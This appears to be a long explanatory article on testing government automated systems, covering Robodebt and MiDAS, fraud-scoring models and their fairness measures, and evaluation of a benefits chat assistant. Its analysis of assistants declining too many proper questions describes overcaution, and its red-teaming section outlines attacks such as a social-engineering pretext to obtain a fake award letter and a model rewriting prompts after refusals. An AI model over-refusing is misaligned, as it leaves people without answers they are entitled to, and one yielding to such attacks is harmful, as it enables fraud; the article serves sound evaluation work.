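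The department ran a pilot and then an interim phase of 100,000 cases, but the results came from a substantially different service from the online system that followed. In the interim phase, everyone who replied spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to explanations and enter the figures. The online system removed this conversation, while the department planned to go from about 20,000 reviews a year to 783,000.

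A legal check would have found the most basic fault. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared debts invalid where the payment depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. In testing terms, the specification lacked a condition requiring such evidence. MC/DC can't reveal this kind of fault because it exercises only the conditions that are present.

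The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach approved a new settlement in June 2026 that provides A$475 million, mostly for compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny, so that outsiders could find such faults.

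### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated findings of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made these findings using "logic trees" that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a federal court ruling, describes the steps. When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, the system recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant had indicated that the error was unintentional.

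The program could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. One claimant said she never saw the questionnaire in her online account. More than a year later, MiDAS billed her for repayment of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

A tester who left a questionnaire unanswered would have expected MiDAS to find fraud, and it would have done so. Lawson records in a second ruling that the agency's director later testified that, apart from the occasional hiccup, "it did what we thought it was to do". The director had the automatic decisions turned off after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor then found that the practice violated federal regulations. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that an appeals court also sharply criticised the system, but held that the agency's leaders should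 not have to face a jury.

The state eventually reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The more frequently quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

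Most claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In other cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a fault like Robodebt's. It reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

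An afternoon spent reviewing ten randomly chosen case files would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If 85% of the computer's findings would fail a proper review, the chance that all ten would pass is 0.15¹⁰, or less than one in 100 million.

Involving staff did not reliably prevent wrong findings. The state also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in which an investigator had been involved. Lawson explains that staff could use the same logic trees to decide whether fraud had occurred, so a person could follow every instruction and reach the same wrong answer.

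When people did not supply information, Robodebt used an average instead, and MiDAS presumed they were guilty. Testers can look for this fault by listing every point where the rules draw a conclusion from a missing answer, then checking each conclusion against the facts for a sample of the people it was applied to.

### How far "near-certainty" goes

The UK framework states that functional testing often gives statistical confidence in models and agents, but "near-certainty for each rule" in rule-based systems. This is fair for the grant, whose conditions are few, readable and exact. The framework also states that this describes how the component works in isolation.

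Rules that pass their own tests can still conflict with each other. In the first draft of the four rules above, rules 2 and 4 would each pass. But a program that stopped at the first matching rule would refuse the family with an income of £22,000, and the same program would pay the family if the rules were in reverse order. A service with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs to check, which is a good reason to use a solver.

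Even a perfect rule set can produce wrong results when its data is wrong. Glenn describes Ms H, who said she had left a job in November 2010. The tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the system raised a debt of A$5,874.53 that later fell to zero. Tests with invented applicants can't find this kind of error, because the tester decides what is true about them. Finding it requires comparing a sample of real records with the evidence behind them.

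Changes in the law are easier to overlook, because the software stays the same and keeps passing its tests. If the income limit rises to £21,000 on 6 April, the old program will still pass all ten original tests on 7 April, including test 5, which now expects the wrong answer. The new tests also need to check that the program uses the limit in force on the date of the claim. Someone who claimed on 5 April with an income of £20,500 should be refused even if the office processes the claim a week later, while someone with the same income who claimed on 6 April should be paid.

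The team can therefore be nearly certain that this version of the program applies these rules, as written, to claims made between stated dates. A lawyer or policy official still has to confirm that the rules are right for those dates, and the test record should name that person.

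## Testing a machine-learning model

The review model has no written rules that a tester can turn into test cases, so the tester has to measure how often it is wrong on claims that were not used to build it. Most of the work comes before that measurement, because poorly chosen test claims can make every later figure look better than it should.

### Checking the data and labels

The tester first checks the data for ordinary faults such as duplicate records and missing ages. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* also recommends checking that the data cover the situations the model will meet, for example by counting the records from each region.

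Labels need more care. A label is the answer recorded for a past claim, here "fraudulent" or "honest". The model learns from the labels and testers score it against them, but a label records a caseworker's decision, which may be wrong. The team can check the labels by giving 200 old claims to two caseworkers who can't see the original decisions. If the two disagree on 30 claims, or 15%, a measured error rate of 5% for the model means little, because the caseworkers disagree with each other three times as often.

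Past reviews also leave gaps, because caseworkers reviewed only the claims that looked suspicious to them and nobody knows how many of the others were fraudulent. If they rarely checked homeowners, the model will learn to rate homeowners as low-risk, and test data from the same reviews will appear to confirm this. Testing on a random sample of all claims, reviewed whatever their score, avoids the problem. This is expensive when fraud is rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, reviewing 1,000 of them will find only about 20 frauds.

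### Holding back the right claims

In a held-out test, the model scores claims that were not used in its training. The result overstates the model's performance if there has been leakage, meaning the model had information it would lack in live use. For example, staff may fill in a "payment suspended" field only once they suspect fraud. A model that relies on this field could do very well in the test but fail in live use, where the field is still blank when the model scores the claim.

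Leakage can also come from the way the team divides the data. Many households claim every year. If the team assigns claims to training and testing at random, a household's 2025 claim may be in the training data and its 2024 claim in the test, so the model is tested on a household whose later claim it was trained on. To prevent this, the team splits the data by time. It trains the model on claims up to December 2024 and tests it on claims from 2025, with every field as it stood on the day the model would have scored the claim. If the service will later open in a new region, the team should also hold back a whole region for testing.

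A test set also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. If they try 20 versions and keep whichever does best on the held-out claims, part of the winning score is luck. They should compare versions on separate validation data and use the test set once, at the end. The UK framework gives 99% accuracy in training but 85% in validation as a sign of overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training data instead of learning a general pattern. Leakage can hide that sign by raising both figures.

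### The confusion matrix, and why "95% accurate" misleads

The team should set its error targets before anyone sees the results, so that it is less tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. Suppose it requires the model to catch at least 75% of fraudulent claims and flag at most 5% of honest ones. The test set has 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and flags 5% of the honest ones, so it meets both targets. A confusion matrix shows the counts.

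| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims, about a quarter, are fraudulent. This share is the model's precision. Most of the flags are false alarms because there are so many more honest claimants than fraudulent ones that 5% of the honest group is more people than 80% of the fraudulent group.

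The model classifies 160 fraudulent and 9,310 honest claims correctly, so it is 94.7% accurate. A supplier could fairly round that to "95% accurate", but the figure is almost no guide to how well the model finds fraud. A program that never flagged a claim would be 98% accurate, and one that missed every fraudulent claim and flagged 300 honest ones would be exactly 95% accurate.

The model is still useful because 160 of the 650 claims it flags are fraudulent, while staff picking 650 claims at random would expect to find 13. Whether that justifies reviewing 490 honest households depends on how a review affects them, which the matrix does not measure.

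Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent. With the same 80% and 5%, precision would be 14% if only 1% of claims were fraudulent and 94% if half were. A team that tests on data with far more fraud than the live service will therefore get far more false alarms than it expects. Amsterdam trained its welfare model, Smart Check, on similarly skewed data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

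Someone also has to choose the threshold, the score above which staff review a claim. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fraud. The developers can draw up the options, but whoever is accountable for the service should choose between them.

### Metamorphic testing

Most live claims have no label, because nobody has investigated them. Metamorphic testing gets round this by checking a relation between two outputs instead of checking either one against a right answer. The tester changes an input in a known way and asks whether the output changes as it should. Two relations would suit the review model:

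- If only the claimant's name changes, the score should stay the same.
- If the gap between declared income and payroll income grows, and nothing else changes, the score should not fall.

To test the second, a tester can take a claim that declares £12,000 where payroll data show £13,000, and raise the payroll figure to £18,000. If the score drops from 0.62 to 0.48, the model has a fault, and the tester can tell this without knowing whether the original claim was honest. Perhaps the training data had very few large gaps, and most of those were clerical errors. A tester can run both checks on every claim in the system with very little effort.

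The relation has to be right. The UK framework suggests that adding small noise to the inputs, such as making a medical image 5% brighter, should not change a prediction. That relation would sometimes be wrong for claims. Adding £1 to savings of £4,999.50 takes a household over the legal limit, so a jump in the score might be reasonable.

Passing is weak evidence, because a model that gave every claim a score of 0.5 would satisfy both relations. The name check also detects only direct use of a name. It would miss a model that treated people of one nationality more harshly because they tend to have moved house more often.

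### Why coverage says little about a learned model

Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a machine-learning model. Suppose the model multiplies 30 details of a claim by 30 weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A single claim runs every line of that program, even if training produced a badly wrong weight, because what the model learned is in the weights, not the code.

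Researchers proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in 2017. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, which each turn their inputs into a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. A neuron has no specified job in the way that a line of code does, so activating every neuron doesn't check anything in particular, even though it looks equivalent to running every line.

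Suppose a network gives high scores to fraudulent claims. Reversing the sign of the weights in its last layer would make it give high scores to honest claims instead. Every neuron before that layer would behave exactly as it did, so the same tests would reach the same coverage of those neurons. A tester could also raise coverage with nonsense inputs, such as a claimant aged 400 with negative rent, without learning anything about real claimants.

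Counting test cases by situation is more informative. If only nine of the 10,000 claims are from people who had just left prison, the tester knows that nine is too few to conclude much about that group.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

The specification sets error limits for each group of claimants, so the tester needs a confusion matrix for each. Deciding which figures should be equal across groups is harder. Suppose the 10,000 test claims divide by age like this, with more fraud among the younger claimants.

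| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 120 (6%) | 80 (1%) |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 96 (80%) | 64 (80%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 94 (5%) | 396 (5%) |
| Precision | 51% | 14% |

The model's false positive rate, the share of honest people it flags, is 5% in both age groups, so the model is fair by that measure. But it is unfair when judged by how often its flags are right, which is about half the time for younger people and one time in seven for older people. Older claimants could reasonably complain that the service investigates them on much weaker grounds.

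The team could equalise precision by using a different threshold for each group. The model might then catch 108 frauds among the under-25s with 324 false alarms, and 48 among older claimants with 144 false alarms. Precision would be 25% for both groups, but the model would flag 17% of honest under-25s and only 2% of honest older claimants.

Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it can't remove the conflict while any errors remain. If p is the fraud rate in a group, r the share of fraud caught and f the false positive rate, then

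precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When p differs between groups, equal values of r and f give unequal precision, unless f is zero. Lighthouse Reports describe the trade-off as mathematically guaranteed whenever the true rates differ. That is slightly too strong, because a team can sometimes equalise f and precision, but not r as well, by catching a larger share of the fraud in one group than in the other.

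The fraud rates may be wrong. If caseworkers had checked young people's claims more closely for years, they would have found more of the fraud in them, which would explain some of the difference between 6% and 1%. Only a review of randomly selected claims could show how much of the difference is real.

Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whom the service may burden and on what grounds. The official accountable for the service, not the data scientists or the supplier, should make that decision after taking legal advice and hearing from claimants. The UK framework calls for technical, policy and legal teams to review the results together, and for a recorded reason if a disparity remains. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists "Is some bias acceptable?" as a question for a bias audit. It points to technical standards that can help, but officials still have to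 decide how many honest pensioners it is acceptable to investigate.

### Comparing the model with what it would replace

The present process makes mistakes too, so the last step is to test it and the model on the same claims. In the benefits service, caseworkers could choose 650 claims from the test period by their usual methods. Reviewers would then investigate those and the model's 650 without knowing which method had picked which claim. If the caseworkers' selection contained 130 fraudulent claims, compared with the model's 160 in the matrix, using the model would find only 30 more.

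Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, which cities rarely do before deploying such systems, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications and send the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 details, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each detail affects the score. The city admitted that the training labels were open to subjective interpretation.

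Officials chose to equalise the rate of wrongful flags across groups, measured as a share of everyone in each group rather than of honest applicants alone. They reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so groups should bear that burden equally. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much that choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
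| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, and the last shows it treating Dutch applicants worse. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data had the label "investigation worthy". That difference makes the measures conflict, and it may partly reflect how caseworkers applied the label.

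The city then tested the model on later applications, from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, although nationality was not one of its inputs. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

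To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past cases of applicants with a Western nationality who were worth investigating and applicants with a non-Western nationality who were not, and less weight to the other cases. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared on the city's measure. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

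The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its public register entry for the model, says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than a member of staff. A live pilot in mid-2023 contradicted both claims. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it that November.

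Lighthouse Reports attribute the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, as would be expected after training on data with so many positive cases. They have no simple explanation for the reversal between groups. The best way to find one would have been to compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications, but the city could not do this because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. Leaving a random fifth of applications with the caseworkers would have preserved the comparison.

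An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had persuaded the city to drop age and several other details from the model. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the model, arguing that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting does not answer that objection, because it does not change the share of applications that are fraudulent.

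### The DWP's Advances model

The DWP kept its model running after finding differences between groups. People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, and since 2021 the model has referred requests it scores as high risk to staff, who approve or refuse them. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness on requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It uses two ratios to compare how often the model refers each group and how often those referrals are "correct", meaning that staff refused the payment.

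| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff were much less likely to find a reason to refuse them. The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

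The result for non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Precision was almost the same for non-UK and UK nationals, so a referral was about equally likely to be correct in either group. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so they were more than twice as likely to have a request held up for review and then approved. By Amsterdam's measure, this would have been a clear disparity.

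The DWP treats it as a good sign when the two ratios move in the same direction. That test seems too easy to pass. The result for couples passed because both ratios were below 1, even though a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a single person's.

The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but said it would retrain it. It noted that a person makes every decision and that the typical delay for an approved request was one day. Staff don't see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, and some of the requests they receive come from a control group. This is a good design, since it makes staff less likely to refuse a request simply because the model flagged it.

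Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP could test. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions, so the DWP had no usable figures for race, sex or disability. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the DWP had shown it, partly through classified material, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality either, so this assurance alone isn't enough to dismiss a ratio of 2.27.

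The evidence that the model works is weaker than it first appears. The DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, which combines requests scored as high and low risk "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the ratio could never exceed 2. For example, if staff refused 30% of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones, they would refuse 15% of the mixed sample, giving a ratio of 2. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would lower it. The DWP may instead have sampled the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results, but readers need to know which before relying on the 2.9 figure.

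Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, reports in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield adds that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. Without that figure, nobody can say what share of the fraud the model catches. The DWP also withholds its description of the training data, and of how representative they were, from its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, so outsiders can't check the first steps of the testing either.

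These figures describe the model before retraining. The DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerns a later assessment of its effectiveness, which is also relevant to judging the model now. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, with outcomes by protected characteristic. The reply, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives no such figures and states that no model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation". The model that the DWP is now testing on Universal Credit reviews would also leave the decision to staff, but it would still determine who has to go through a review by selecting the claims.

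## Testing a generative system

Once testers know which claims were fraudulent, they can count the review model's errors. The chat assistant replies in sentences, so someone has to judge each reply. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published voluntary guidance on how to do this, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It has three steps: identify the risks and set thresholds, test the outputs and then the components, and analyse the results.

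### Choosing the risks and the pass marks

IMDA focuses on the five risks it considers most common. The table applies them to the benefits assistant, with example thresholds its team might choose.

| Risk | How the assistant might fail | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It gives the savings limit as £6,000 | At least 95% of answers contain no false claim |
| Bias in decision making | It tells mothers to apply, but tells fathers in the same position to seek advice first | Same advice in at least 98% of question pairs that differ only in the parent's sex |
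| Undesirable content | It gives harmful advice to someone who mentions self-harm | No failures |
| Data leakage | It repeats a National Insurance number that another user typed | No failures |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages designed to get round its safety rules) | A user talks it into writing a fake award letter | It resists at least 95% of attempts |

The second row needs testing even though the assistant doesn't decide claims. A father who reads a discouraging answer may never apply, and the service would have no record that he was put off.

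IMDA sets no universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry service require different levels of accuracy. It distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A "hard gate" allows no failures in the test and suits cases where a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. Other thresholds can be based on comparison, for example with the previous version or with people doing the same job. If helpline staff answer 92% of the test questions correctly, 95% is a defensible target for the assistant.

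As with the review model's error targets, the team should set these thresholds before testing, though IMDA accepts later changes if they are properly justified, for example by a new safeguard further along. A system can get a high overall score despite serious failures. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 test messages and by default requires 95% safe responses, so a chatbot could respond unsafely to 80 of them and still pass. A single failure on a high-stakes message therefore requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

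### What 17 organisations chose to test

Much of the Starter Kit grew out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the pilot in February 2025 and matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had generative applications. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a tool for investigating money laundering.

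Each organisation chose which risks to test for. Inaccuracy was the most common, chosen for 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, with nine each. Unfair bias was chosen for five. The specific risks depended heavily on the setting. A chatbot for public bodies in Malaysia had to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities, while the makers of a scam checker worried that criminals would trick it into calling a fraudulent message genuine.

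Because of these choices, testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks. A public benchmark can test for toxic language, which is much the same problem in many applications, but it contains no questions about a particular hospital's reports or a particular bank's internal policies. Most testers therefore needed new material, and 13 of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or generating it. Testers typically used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A public body could use those figures for a first budget.

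The pilot's organisers did not ask for the test results, so their report is evidence of what testers do but can't show which methods found the most faults. The main later product is the Starter Kit. The draft that accompanied the pilot covered four risks, and the January 2026 version added bias.

### Building a test set from real questions

IMDA suggests a test set of at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The benefits team could take 200 questions from helpline transcripts and the website's search box, removing personal details but keeping the original wording. A claimant might type "bf moved in do i lose grant", without the words "partner", "household" or "income", and an official who knows the rules would be unlikely to invent that question.

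A purely random sample would include too few questions on some important subjects. For example, a wrong answer about a change in the household could leave someone in debt, but if 3% of enquiries concern such changes, 200 random questions would include about six of them. The team could include 40 instead and give each one less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

A language model can produce more questions from the guidance pages with little effort, but these tend to repeat the page's wording, so the assistant will probably find the answer more easily than it would for a real claimant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a partial remedy. The testing company put 2,800 questions to Singapore Airlines' search assistant. About two-thirds were entirely synthetic, and the rest were questions from the airline's own tests, altered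 with misspellings, synonyms and similar changes.

The set also needs questions that the assistant should decline. The most useful are close to the assistant's subject, such as "how much does my neighbour get?" or "should we live apart so we qualify?" KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, creates more of these questions by removing a piece of information and asking a question that depends on it. If the assistant still explains how joint accounts count after the benefits team removes the page on them, the answer did not come from the guidance.

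Declining too often is also a fault. Suppose the assistant answers 180 of 200 proper questions and gets 171 right, an accuracy of 95%. A more cautious version answers 140 and gets 137 right. Its accuracy is higher, at 98%, but 34 fewer people get a correct answer. The team should therefore report both the assistant's accuracy and the share of proper questions it answers.

### Writing a rubric

The rubric for the question about a partner's new job awarded points for particular facts. For longer answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two measures:

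precision = correct claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims in the answer / all claims in the reference answer

Suppose an expert's reference answer has four claims: the partner's income counts, the income limit is £20,000, the savings limit is £5,000, and the claimant must report the job immediately. The assistant replies that the partner's income counts, the income limit is £20,000, and the claimant can report the job at the end of the year. Two of its three claims are correct, so precision is 67%. It includes two of the four reference claims, so completeness is 50%.

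These measures give every claim equal weight. If the assistant had given the right advice about reporting but the wrong opening hours for the helpline, precision could still have been 67%, with much less harm done. Resaro lists weighting by importance as future work. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy summary, which might be unacceptable if it omits the number of polyps. The benefits rubric should likewise fail any answer that gives wrong advice about reporting a change.

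Each criterion also needs precise wording. "Faithful to the guidance" could mean that the guidance supports every claim, or only that it contradicts none. If the assistant says that payments usually arrive on a Tuesday and the guidance doesn't mention days, the answer fails the first test but passes the second.

### Testing retrieval apart from the answer

The benefits assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) builds, works the same way, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A wrong answer can therefore occur either because the search missed the right passage or because the model had the passage and misused it.

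To tell them apart, testers record the passages that the search found for each question and compare them with the ones an expert marked as necessary. Retrieval recall is the share of necessary passages that the search found, and retrieval precision is the share of found passages that were relevant. IMDA advises starting with recall, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant material. Testers separately check whether the passages support each claim in the answer.

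Suppose the assistant gets 24 of 200 questions wrong, and in 17 of those cases the search never found the right passage. Rewriting the model's instructions might help with the other seven, but most of the improvement has to come from the search.

Correct answers need this check as well. The model may have learned the £20,000 limit during training and stated it correctly even though the search returned an irrelevant page. When the limit rises to £21,000, the model could keep giving the old figure even after the team has updated the guidance.

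An ordinary program, rather than a model or a person, can judge some intermediate results. Changi General Hospital, one of the pilot's participants, had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. Its testers compared the facts the application had extracted with an expert's version, then used an ordinary program to apply the medical guideline's decision tree to those facts. The benefits team already has such a program, the rule checker. The team can invent households, ask the assistant whether each one qualifies, and compare the replies with the rule checker's results.

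### Using one model to grade another

Experts can read 200 answers once, but not after every small change, so many teams use a model grader, often called "LLM-as-a-judge". This is a second language model that receives the question, the answer, the rubric and usually a reference answer. In the Singapore pilot, model graders and human reviewers were each used for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications.

IMDA warns that model graders can give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer answers and lack the same understanding as the model they are grading. Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC, a contributor to the AI Verify Foundation's report, adds that a grader may be biased when it comes from the same family as the model under test. PwC had not seen this in its assessments, but it has built testing tools around model graders, so independent evidence would be more convincing. In 2026, IMDA thought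 graders might not yet perform well enough on subjective topics, where people also disagree.

A general reliability figure would be of limited use, because a grader that reliably spots a wrong savings limit may miss an answer that is accurate but misleading. The benefits team needs to check its grader on its own questions by having experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's results.

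The rate at which the grader agrees with the experts is misleading in the same way as the review model's accuracy figure. If 10% of answers are wrong, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. The team should instead measure the share of wrong answers that the grader flags and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake.

Suppose these are 90% and 20%, and the grader flags 27% of all answers. If w is the true error rate, then

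0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.27

This simplifies to 0.7w = 0.07, so the true error rate, w, is 10%. The counts for 1,000 answers show why this is so much lower than 27%.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This grader agrees with the experts on only 81% of answers, yet it is far more useful than the one that passes everything. The correction also affects how the team should interpret improvements. If the next version of the assistant reduces the flagged share only slightly, from 27% to 23.5%, the true error rate has halved to 5%.

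The result is sensitive to the two measured rates. If the grader flags 24% of right answers rather than the measured 20%, the same 27% implies an error rate of about 4.5%. An expert sample of 200 answers could easily miss a difference that small. The rates can also change when the assistant changes. If a new model writes longer answers and the grader tends to pass longer answers, it may flag fewer of them only because of their length. The experts should repeat their check after any change to the assistant's model or to the grader.

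### Benchmarks and red teaming

Benchmarks are useful for comparing systems because every system gets the same questions. The ODI (Open Data Institute) has released CitizenQuery-UK, which tests how accurately language models answer citizens' questions about government services. The benefits team could use it to choose a model. But a high score would not show that the finished assistant states the rules of this grant correctly or that its search works.

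Benchmarks also miss rare failures. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 test messages, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA states. At that failure rate, a test of 10,000 messages has only a 63% chance of producing any failures.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Testers can adapt to each reply, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. A tester might tell the benefits assistant that she trains caseworkers, ask for a sample award letter, and then ask it to fill in a real name. IMDA recommends including subject experts and ordinary users as well as people who know technical attack methods. Another model can also attack the system, rewriting its messages after each refusal. The company Prism Eval used this method to test Changi Airport's chatbot.

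One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. But if three out of 60 attempts succeed, the team can't conclude that the assistant fails 5% of the time, because the testers chose attempts that were likely to succeed and most claimants aren't attacking the assistant. If all 60 attempts fail, the team knows only that these testers didn't find a weakness with the methods and time they had.

Red teaming can test ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks. For an exercise in late 2024, IMDA recruited experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models. They found bias in both kinds of test, most often as gender stereotypes in caregiving situations.

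### Analysing the results

In the third step, the team compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix. Suppose the assistant answers 192 of the 200 questions (96%) without a false claim, which is above the 95% target. Five of the eight failures concern joint savings, which only 12 questions cover. The team has met its target, but the assistant still has a serious fault because it misleads nearly half of the people who ask about joint savings.

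Adding an instruction that covers those five questions would be the quickest way to make them pass, but a claimant who words the question differently might still get the wrong answer. GDS rules out fixes aimed at particular queries because GOV.UK Chat covers a wide range of subjects, and the same reasoning applies to a smaller service. After a repair, the benefits team should write new questions on joint savings and rerun the full set, since a change that improves answers on one subject can worsen them on another. It should also ask the assistant some of the questions several times.

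### Seven chatbots on voting

In October 2026 an American nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, published a test of seven chatbots on that year's midterm elections. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's sampled answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

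How testers reach a chatbot can also affect the result. A developer interface lets software send questions directly to a model, bypassing the public app, so some of the app's safeguards may be missing. A test of what voters see should therefore use the public app.

A public body that builds its own assistant normally accesses the model through a developer interface, which may not include the consumer app's safeguards. The body has to add its own safeguards and then test the service through the page that claimants will see.

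The error rate depends heavily on the questions and how the answers are marked. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. The two studies used different questions and sets of chatbots, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots answering election questions.

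Results also varied by language. When the nonprofit asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A benefits team that tests only in English would miss a gap like this.

### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

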